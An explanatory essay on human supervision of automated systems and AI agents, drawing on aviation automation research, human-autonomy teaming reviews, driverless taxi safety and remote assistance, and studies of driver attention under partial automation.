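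Most users of AI agents have no training in supervising them. An airline can give its pilots the extra training that Bainbridge called for, but nobody can require it of a person who downloads an agent to do her taxes. She also has no accounting skills to lose, so she is more like a client who has to judge an accountant's work without being able to do it herself.

Finally, people are often involved only at intervals. The vigilance findings don't apply to a person who starts an agent, goes to lunch and reads the result. If she misses an error, she may have read too quickly or not known what to look for. Research on proofreading, or on how managers review their staff's work, might predict her mistakes better than research on vigilance. She may also have several agents running at once, which *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes as increasingly common.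 The standard models of human-automation interaction mostly cover one person with one machine.

We might expect more trouble than the old findings suggest because the AI is updated and can choose how to do a task, but less because people review its work at intervals. These differences are good reasons to distrust a simple extrapolation, but we can't tell from them what pattern to expect instead.

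### Studies of machines as teammates

If autonomous systems are partners, studies of teams should be a better guide than studies of autopilots. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in a review also called *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found 76 articles reporting empirical work on teams of people and autonomous systems. People usually cite the review under the name of another author, Thomas O'Neill, who explained in his slides *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that the field had lacked common criteria for what counted as such a team.

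*Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, a set of slides by another author, McNeese, lists the reviewers' criteria. At least two team members had to work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one had to be an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency.

The reviewers used a ten-level scale from older research on automation to decide how much agency a machine needs to count as a teammate. Up to level 4, a machine at most narrows the options for a person, which they counted as no autonomy. At level 5 it carries out its own proposal if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts without asking. By this test, a navigation aid is a tool, while a coding agent that asks permission before each command is partly autonomous and could count as a teammate.

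The reviewers separated teammates from tools with a scale from older automation research. They acknowledged that the boundary was a matter of degree and would move as technology changed, and they called that research a vital foundation. They also held that a team exists only if people recognise the agent as a distinct member. This is a reasonable definition, but it means the review can't show that autonomy turns a machine into a partner, because the definition already requires people to see it as one.

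The 76 articles covered six topics: the agent's characteristics, the make-up of the team, the task, differences between people, training and communication. If each article had covered only one topic, there would be only about thirteen per topic. Schelble and colleagues found clear and consistent results in some areas, but they asked for more research on the mechanisms that connect a team's inputs to its performance. It is hard to say whether a result will hold for a new kind of agent without knowing those mechanisms.

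A newer review has more studies but looser criteria. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) narrowed 1,084 records to 104 studies published from 2015 to 2025. They searched for phrases such as "human-AI teaming" and set no minimum level of autonomy. They did not formally assess each study's quality because the designs varied too much. Their search ended in August 2025, so it missed any tests of agents released since then.

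Kargarnovin and colleagues concluded that teaming works best when users can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate. That advice would apply equally well to an autopilot. They also mention military settings in which people monitored AI inadequately, had poor situation awareness and trusted it too much or too little. These problems are familiar from research on automation, even though the studies describe the machine as a teammate.

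Some evidence suggests that comparing an autonomous agent to a human teammate overstates how well it works with others. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reviews research in which teams with an autonomous agent scored significantly lower than all-human teams on a measure of how well they noticed and dealt with unexpected events together. The explanation offered is that the agents didn't anticipate what their teammates would need. A present-day language model might do better because people can ask it about its plans, but being able to answer questions doesn't mean it will realise when a colleague needs to know something.

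### How people respond to machines that talk

The proposal by de Visser, Pak and Shaw depends on people responding to machines somewhat as they respond to each other. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found evidence that they do. People sometimes applied rules of politeness and gender stereotypes to computers. In a 1996 experiment, the researchers varied whether a participant and a computer depended on each other in their work. Participants in the interdependent pairs saw the computer as more similar to themselves and themselves as more cooperative than other participants did. They also thought the computer's information was friendlier and of higher quality, and conformed to it more.

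Conforming to a machine because it is on your team could look just like automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people allocate attention. The cause matters for design because putting the evidence next to the recommendation might help an inattentive user but do little for one who feels loyal to the machine.

The experiment is also a problem for the view it is meant to support. The participants used an ordinary 1996 computer with hardly any autonomy, and their responses changed because the experimenters changed the working relationship. If people could already treat such a machine as a teammate, AI agents may only strengthen an existing effect.

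If people respond to AI socially, they could repeat some of the failures of human teams. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, compares excessive trust in autopilots with junior crew members' deference to a captain. Such deference contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, where junior crew were reluctant to challenge the KLM captain. A user who is reluctant to contradict a fluent, confident agent may resemble those crew members more than an operator who forgets to check a gauge.

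It is less clear whether people trust a machine more or less when it is human-like. *Designing trust in virtual assistants* (2019) describes two opposing predictions about initial trust. One is that people will trust a human-like agent less than a plain one if they think computers are more capable, rational and objective than humans. The other is that they will trust it more if they respond to computers as social actors, because its human features make a new system seem familiar and controllable.

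These ideas also suggest that someone who expected a plain aid to be nearly perfect may lose a lot of trust when it fails, while someone using a human-like agent may excuse the error, since people make mistakes too. But people don't always lose trust in a plain machine when they should. The drivers on Rudin-Brown and Parker's test track kept trusting a plain cruise control after it failed.

De Visser and his colleagues proposed that autonomous systems should actively repair trust. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as something an autonomous system does to raise a person's trust after the system's own actions have lowered it. For example, an assistant that has booked the wrong flight might apologise or explain what went wrong. The paper cites a 2022 review in which Esterwood and Robert found no consistent effects of trust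 repair in studies with robots, so designers can't yet count on a particular repair working. This doesn't refute the comparison with human relationships, because apologies between people don't always work either.

Restoring trust can also be the wrong aim. Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be one that gets 99% of bookings right or one that gets 90% right. She therefore expects it to succeed 94.5% of the time. If its first booking is wrong, the probability that she has the worse agent rises from 0.5 to

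0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

and she should now expect it to succeed about 91% of the time. If both agents would apologise in the same way, the apology tells her nothing about which one she has. It would be a mistake for her to trust the agent more because of it. An explanation could justify some recovery in trust if it showed that the error came from a fault that someone had since fixed.

### The reply that the principles have not changed

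In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), who works at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rejects much of this talk of partners. He argues that the basic principles of human-automation interaction haven't changed. He takes four requirements from the National Academies report, including that people can predict an AI system, trust it appropriately and control it in time. He then replaces "AI" with a blank in each requirement, and "automation" fits all four blanks just as well.

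His reason is that operators have to deal with what a system does and seldom need to know how it works inside. Someone who dictates a message to her phone cares about speed and accuracy, and usually doesn't know whether the software uses machine learning. Kaliardos makes an exception for explainability, because a system based on machine learning may be unable to give the reasons for a recommendation, and operators sometimes need them.

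He also thinks the language of teamwork is too vague for engineering. It isn't clear how anyone would test whether a machine has "mutual trust" with a pilot. Under FAA guidance, even "situation awareness" isn't enough on its own to describe what a cockpit display is for. The description of a display of nearby traffic has to include how pilots will use it, such as to find other aircraft out of the window or prepare for a manoeuvre.

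The test with the blank is a good answer to the claim that the word "AI" makes the old research obsolete, but a weaker answer to the five differences, because a principle can stay true while becoming much harder to satisfy. For example, people should be able to predict what both cruise control and an AI agent will do, but cruise control is far easier to predict. Kaliardos himself says that new automated functions can affect people in unknown ways, whatever software runs them.

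Two of his assumptions also don't fit current agents well. His discussion of machine learning assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during operation, which leaves out updates. The approval process he describes relies on specialists examining potentially hundreds of defined functions, but nobody can list every function of an agent that accepts almost any request in ordinary language.

The article in Communications of the ACM is a reasonable compromise. It applies aviation's lessons about vigilance, taking over control, skill loss and automation bias to AI. It also says that designers need to consider new priorities, because AI systems are general, have more agency and can produce plausible but false output.

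### Autonomy is more than one thing

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) raise a problem for both views in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They argue that autonomy combines self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to take care of itself) with self-directedness (its freedom from outside control), so it isn't one quantity that a machine can have more or less of.

These are close to capability and autonomy as defined earlier, but Bradshaw and colleagues stress that self-sufficiency depends on the situation. A thermostat regulates a living room without help, but it isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. Different combinations lead to different problems:

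| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act beyond its abilities | Poor understanding: people can't follow what a competent machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people still have to do much of the work | Under-reliance: people hold back a machine that could do the job |

NASA's early Mars rovers were an example of under-reliance. They could do more on their own, but a large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have been so serious.

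Companies can change an AI agent's capability and autonomy separately. If a company installs a better model but still requires approval for every step, the likely problem is under-reliance, whereas if it removes the approvals without changing the model, the likely problem is over-trust. When researchers change both in an experiment and report the effect of "more autonomy", we can't tell which change mattered. Claims that machines become partners above some level of autonomy have the same problem.

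Bradshaw and colleagues partly agree with those who see AI as a partner. They argue that people can work well with a competent machine only if they can observe, understand and predict what it is doing. But they also expected even the best machine agents to remain limited in the range of things they could do for the foreseeable future. That expectation now looks wrong, since one language model can draft a contract, write software and plan a trip. People therefore have to predict a machine that can behave in many more ways than Bradshaw and colleagues had in mind.

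### What each view predicts

Researchers could test the two views by giving people the same agent, with the same errors, through either a plain form or a friendly conversation. If the old patterns carry over, the number of errors people miss should depend mainly on the agent's reliability and people's other tasks. If people treat the agent as a partner, the conversation should change how much they check its work and how they react to an error.

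Another test is to give people time to review finished work with no other task competing for their attention. If complacency is a problem of attention, they should catch most of the errors they would otherwise miss. If open-ended tasks create a different problem, many errors should remain, because people gave unclear instructions, didn't think about the means the agent would use or couldn't recognise a mistake. A version of the test with errors that anyone could recognise would help to separate lack of attention from lack of knowledge.

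A third test would follow the same users for months and change the model partway through. If people form a fixed view of a machine, they should keep checking at the old rate until they notice a failure. If they respond to it as a partner, those who have worked with the agent for longer should also forgive more errors from the new model. An hour-long laboratory study can't test this, which is one reason for the long-term workplace studies that Kargarnovin and colleagues call for.

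## The view that the problems end when no supervisor is needed

All of these tests assume that somebody checks the agent's work. A third view is that the need for checking causes the problems. On this view, people become complacent and are slow to take over because the automation is incomplete. It works well enough that they stop paying attention, but not well enough to run without them. Full automation would end both problems because it would need no supervisor.

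### Norman's diagnosis

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that poor feedback caused the accidents that people blamed on too much automation. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

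In another case, a flight engineer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge and mentioned it to the captain. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of one side, and the autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the plane level. All three crew members could have seen the wheel move, but the movement was easy to overlook. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed it too, although he had read the accident report.

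Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered. United Airlines had earlier run simulator tests in which the captain pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. A human colleague who gives no feedback can therefore leave someone as badly informed as an autopilot that gives none.

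Norman then imagined a captain handing control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably mention that he was having to correct more and more, and the captain would start looking for the reason. Autopilots of the time couldn't give such a warning. Norman said they had an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over the flying but not enough to handle every abnormal situation or keep the crew informed. He wanted automation to become either less intelligent or more so.

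The problems could be solved either by equipment that needs no operator or by better communication with the people who remain, and those who expect the problems to end usually emphasise only the first. Norman agreed that equipment which never failed and could handle every situation would need no operator, and so no feedback. But he also said designers should always expect unexpected events, and most of his advice was about improving communication with the remaining people.

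Norman's other solution is now easier to try, since an AI agent can comment on its own work in plain language. But comments don't fully replace monitoring, because an agent can't report an error it hasn't noticed, and a captain who is used to a talkative first officer may take silence to mean that all is well. He also warned that too much feedback becomes nagging, a problem similar to the flood of output that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

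### Google's abandoned handover

Google's self-driving car project tested partial automation in 2013 by lending cars that could drive themselves on motorways to a handful of employees with long commutes. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, the employees agreed to watch the road and stay alert. They knew that cameras would film them and that Google would take the car away if they broke the rules.

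*Is Human Involvement a Liability When It Comes to Autonomous Driving?* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that the cameras recorded people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at 56 mph. Two former engineers described employees climbing into the back seat while the car was moving, according to the blog DSHR (2026). A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that needed no human intervention. John Krafcik, who later ran the business under the name Waymo, said drivers found it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness" (*Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, Lincoln Daily News).

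Employees stopped paying attention even though they had accepted explicit rules and knew that someone would see them break those rules. But this was not a controlled experiment. Krafcik joined two years afterwards, and Waymo had a commercial reason to tell the story, since its competitors sold cars that drivers had to supervise. His account doesn't include how many employees stopped paying attention or how soon. It does explain why one company thought it would be easier to build a car that needs no driver than to keep a driver alert.

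### The safety record of driverless taxis

Waymo now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so it is the best available test of this view. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It compared about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places over the same period.

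The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, while people report only about half of their crashes. The IIHS researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers.

The difference varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall. Crashes that involved no other vehicle were 85% less frequent, as one would expect if removing drowsy, drunk and distracted drivers prevents crashes.

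Waymo publishes its own figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures for several kinds of crash with a reported injury are:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
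| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front, but it does less to prevent another vehicle from hitting the car from behind.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, at 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). The company has an interest in the result, but it releases the underlying data, and the IIHS result supports it. The baseline is a bigger limitation, because average human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The human figures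 also leave out freeways, don't adjust for the time of day and come from cities with little snow. Only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

Crash figures also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Philip Koopman made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. A car can be much safer than people on average and still keep making a mistake that few people make.

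The record shows that a car can be safer than the average driver without anyone supervising it on the road, but not that removing the supervisor made it safer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the same software on the same roads with and without a person ready to take over. Companies choose when to remove the driver, and they have good reason to wait until the software performs well, so the benefit may come mostly from better software.

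### When a person makes the result worse

A supervisor can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments that compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

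These experiments predate today's AI agents, so the average is a historical result and shouldn't be used to predict how well people work with current models. But simple arithmetic suggests why the pattern might last. Suppose an AI makes the right decision with probability a. A reviewer corrects a fraction d of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a fraction f of its correct decisions. The accuracy of the two together is

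a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

and the reviewer improves the result only if (1 − a)d is greater than af.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 93.2%. If the AI improves to 99%, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 97.5%, because there are far fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly overrule.

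A completely complacent reviewer, who approves everything, has no effect on accuracy, because d and f are both zero. Removing this reviewer would be an improvement, because the company is paying a salary for nothing and may believe it has a safeguard that doesn't exist.

But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. It supports removing routine review of a very accurate system, though a check can still be worthwhile where an error would be very expensive, as with the clerk's supplier payments.

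### The people who remain

Driverless taxis still depend on people. Engineers repair the software, investigators work out what went wrong, and passengers decide where to go. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, so they can't be watching each one. They wait for a car to send a request, answer it and return to a pool. Waymo told the office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and usually resolves the problem before anyone answers.

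This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem because nobody has to keep watching a car that rarely needs help. But an assistant starts each situation out of the loop, without having seen what led up to it.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Several human drivers also passed the bus, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

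Companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's 2026 report on the letters, says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when the car can check the advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path blocked by a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the software asks a person whether a bus has its signals on because it can't tell, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

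Tesla gives its assistants more control. It told the senator that, as a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported two crashes in Austin that happened while remote operators were driving. In one, the operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reported a third crash, in which a car hit a tree stump while an operator was helping it out of a dead-end road.

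We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because all seven companies the senator wrote to refused to say how often their assistants intervene. Three crashes could be a large or a tiny share of Tesla's remote drives. But the companies expect human lapses. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work and keeps their phones out of reach, and Tesla has software to detect inattention.

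As the software improves, the remaining requests may get harder. Motional, another of the seven companies, said that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. These shares don't show how many requests there are in total, but the change fits Bainbridge's point that people get the jobs nobody has managed to automate.

### When every car needs help at once

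A small group of assistants can serve a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars needed help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. These requests piled up, so answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

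This can happen quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 assistants serve 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If each car asks for help once an hour, fewer than half of the assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 6,000 requests arrive each hour and the queue grows by 3,600 an hour, so the system can fail even if no assistant is careless.

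At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to an account of a city hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have needed to move them in a particular order. That is hard if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

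Every ordinary car had its own driver, though that driver might have been inattentive. With remote assistance, a company needs far fewer people and can train them better, but all its cars share them, so when too many cars need help at once, there can be nobody free to respond. The same could happen to a company whose agents all send their doubtful cases to one small team.

### A taxi ride and an open-ended task

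A taxi ride has a fixed aim. The passenger names a destination, and everyone already agrees that the car should obey traffic law and not hit anyone. After the ride, it's easy to tell whether the car arrived. Crashes leave damage and reports, so the IIHS could judge the cars by their crashes per mile without watching every trip.

Most work that people might give an AI agent isn't like this. The manager who asked for a summary of customer complaints didn't know what she wanted until she read it, and a flawless agent wouldn't have changed that. People can still misstate their goals even when the agent carries out its instructions perfectly.

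Summaries also have no equivalent of crashes per mile. If a summary leaves out a serious complaint, the board may never hear of it. Some delegated work is closer to a taxi ride in this respect, such as converting a thousand files to a new format when a program can check every result. The case for removing the supervisor is much stronger for that kind of work.

### What happens if nobody answers

A good way to test whether a system still has a supervisor is to see what happens when it asks for help and nobody answers. If it can wait without doing harm, a slow or distracted helper only causes delay. For example, an agent that pays suppliers can hold a doubtful invoice until Monday. It then largely stops being a safety problem if the helper is complacent or slow to take over, provided that the agent recognises doubtful cases and someone has measured how often it is wrong about the cases it treats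 as clear. People can measure this only if the agent's aim is clear enough for them to agree on what counts as an error.

If waiting for a helper's answer does harm, the helper is still part of the safety system, whatever the company calls the job. Waymo's cars were designed to cope without an immediate answer, and on an ordinary day a stationary car may be only a nuisance, but in the power cut stationary cars held up an ambulance. The same is true if the software acts on a helper's wrong answer that it can't check, as in Austin.

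Silent errors are worse, because the machine sends no request for help. Without a supervisor, the first person to notice an error may be someone who never agreed to check for one. If a company lets an agent send out bills without review, its customers have to find the mistakes.

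## Whether drivers pay less attention as cars do more

Unlike driverless taxis, most cars that can steer themselves still need someone to watch the road. They are useful for studying attention because researchers can give the same person the same drive and change only how much the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels of automation:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
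|---|---|---|
| 0 | No continuous control | Drives |
| 1 | Controls speed or steering, as with adaptive cruise control (ACC) | Does the rest |
| 2 | Controls speed and steering together | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions and never needs rescuing there | Rides |
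| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides |

Drivers lose their last continuous task, steering, at Level 2, but they aren't allowed to stop watching the road until Level 3. The question is whether they start paying less attention at Level 2, when they have less to do, or only at Level 3, when the rules allow it.

### A small change and a large one

De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) made the broadest comparison, in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. They compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control and with "highly automated driving", a term they used for any system that controlled speed and steering together, so the category mixes Level 2 with Level 3.

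Drivers in 32 studies rated their workload, and the reviewers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and 22.7 with highly automated driving. Twelve studies also gave drivers a task on a screen in the car, such as comparing shapes, to do at their own pace. Drivers completed 12% more of these tasks with ACC than when driving manually, and 161% more with highly automated driving.

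Drivers' attention seems to drop abruptly when the car takes over the steering, and de Winter and colleagues have a good explanation. A person who steers has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) takes over the pedals but not the steering, so the driver still has to keep looking. Once the car steers too, the driver can look away for much longer.

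The averages make the step look more certain than it is, because they combine different sets of experiments. Only eight experiments measured workload in all three conditions. Six of them came from Young and Stanton, and Stanton also co-wrote the review. In those six, average workload fell from about 61 to 53 with ACC and then to 15 when the car also steered. In one of the other two, workload fell steadily, by six points with each increase in automation. In the other, ACC made no difference and fuller automation lowered workload by seven points.

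The 161% average increase in screen tasks also depends partly on one experiment with ten drivers, who completed more than five times as many tasks when the car did the driving. Without that experiment, the average increase would be about 127%. Still, drivers completed more tasks with highly automated driving in all nine experiments that tested it.

In a simulator experiment, drivers who could choose whether to use a DVD player did so 2.6% of the time when driving manually, 4% with adaptive cruise control and 32.5% when the car also steered. On a test track, researchers warned 30 people that the automatic steering might fail and that they would have to step in, but eight still fell asleep.

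But automation can make drivers either more or less aware of the road, depending on how they use the attention it frees. In a military convoy, 12 drivers who had to look for objects along the route found 47% of them when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In a simulator where drivers had other tasks to do, they noticed 63% of sudden roadside events with automation and 77% without.

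### Cars that call the driver back

A Level 3 car lets its driver look away from the road but is supposed to warn her in time to take over. De Winter and colleagues describe two simulator experiments that show how much depends on the timing of that warning. In one, the automation failed two seconds before a curve, an alarm sounded at the same moment, and all five drivers went off the road. In the other, inattentive drivers received a takeover request five or seven seconds before they would have reached a stationary object, and they avoided it.

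Drivers who got five seconds of warning were more likely to brake and less likely to check their mirrors than those who got seven. They avoided the object, but on a real road a car behind could hit them if they stopped suddenly. A test that only measures whether drivers hit the object can make a short warning look better than it is.

A car can only alert its driver to a problem it detects. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports another simulator experiment, in which people reacted quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation broke down and the only sign was that their own car was driving slowly. Nothing on the road required a response, and a car may drive slowly for many reasons other than a failure.

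### Four weeks with a partly automated car

The experiments in the 2014 review lasted an hour on average, and nearly all took place in simulators. The insurers' research body, IIHS, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent instrumented cars to volunteers for a month to see what happens as people get used to a system.

In the first trial, ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using it, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

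*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) then compared this group with two more, 29 drivers in total. Analysts used video to code how often drivers did something else that needed their hands and eyes, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of motorway time that drivers spent on these activities in the first and second halves of the month.

| Group | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
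|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| Second | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| Third | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

In the first two groups, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. That fits the idea that people relax as they get used to a system, but the small number of hours driven is a reason for caution. The second group's 24.7% comes from ten people driving for a total of 0.6 hours. They were distracted for about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming or doing similar things.

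IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups of drivers were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For the first two groups, this was true only in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, both groups spent about 11% of their Pilot Assist time (weighted by hours) on other activities, slightly less than when they drove manually.

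The third group provides much better evidence, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist on, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. But they were already that distracted in the first two weeks, so this doesn't show attention declining over the month.

This group differed from the others in several ways. Reagan and colleagues had recruited people who drove more on motorways, the training emphasized the system's benefits more, and Volvo had updated the software twice by then. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and they may have chosen easy stretches of road where they would have felt freer to look away even without it.

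Phone use and hands-off driving varied just as much. The first group typed on or otherwise manipulated a phone for 1.3% of its Pilot Assist time in the first half of the month and 6.3% in the second, while the other groups stayed below 1%. The share of time the first group drove with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, and the third group's rose from 1.5% to 2%. The second group almost never took both hands off the wheel.

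Adaptive cruise control (ACC) on its own did not consistently increase distraction in any group, which supports the idea that attention drops when the car takes over the steering. The drivers on Rudin-Brown and Parker's test track did more side tasks with ACC, but the experimenters had assigned those tasks.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driver may watch the road and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments run for Volvo with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later described in detail how 76 of them reacted to an obstacle that their car did nothing to avoid.

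Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The car followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car throughout and intervene if necessary, and had mentioned that it might not handle objects in the lane. A reminder appeared if participants looked away for too long or too often.

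The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Participants could first see it as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The vehicle in front then blocked their view until it suddenly changed lanes, leaving them about three seconds to react. Their own car neither braked nor warned them.

Twenty-one of the 76 participants (28%) hit the obstacle. All but one participant had been looking at the road constantly for the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and almost half never steered.

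Requiring people to hold the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. Both groups also began steering at about the same time.

The drivers who crashed differed from the others in what they expected. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. Of the 46 people who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 30 with lower trust did. A driver who sees an obstacle still has to decide whether she or the car will deal with it. If she thinks the car will, it makes sense to wait, and she may realise her mistake too late to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to act will let an obstacle grow larger in their view before they respond.

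However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had hit the garbage bag had an obvious reason to say they thought the car would avoid it. Earlier behaviour mattered as well, since 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They may have looked away because they trusted the car, or looking away may have kept them from noticing how it behaved. All 76 participants used the automation, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have crashed while driving manually.

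A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, similarly found that automation made no consistent difference to when drivers first looked at a hazard, but that drivers using it began to brake or steer later and came closer to a collision.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was on, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

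In its 2017 report, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield, and the Tesla driver for not paying attention because he relied too much on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him stay disengaged for long periods. The car monitored his attention by tracking how he handled the steering wheel, a method the NTSB considered ineffective.

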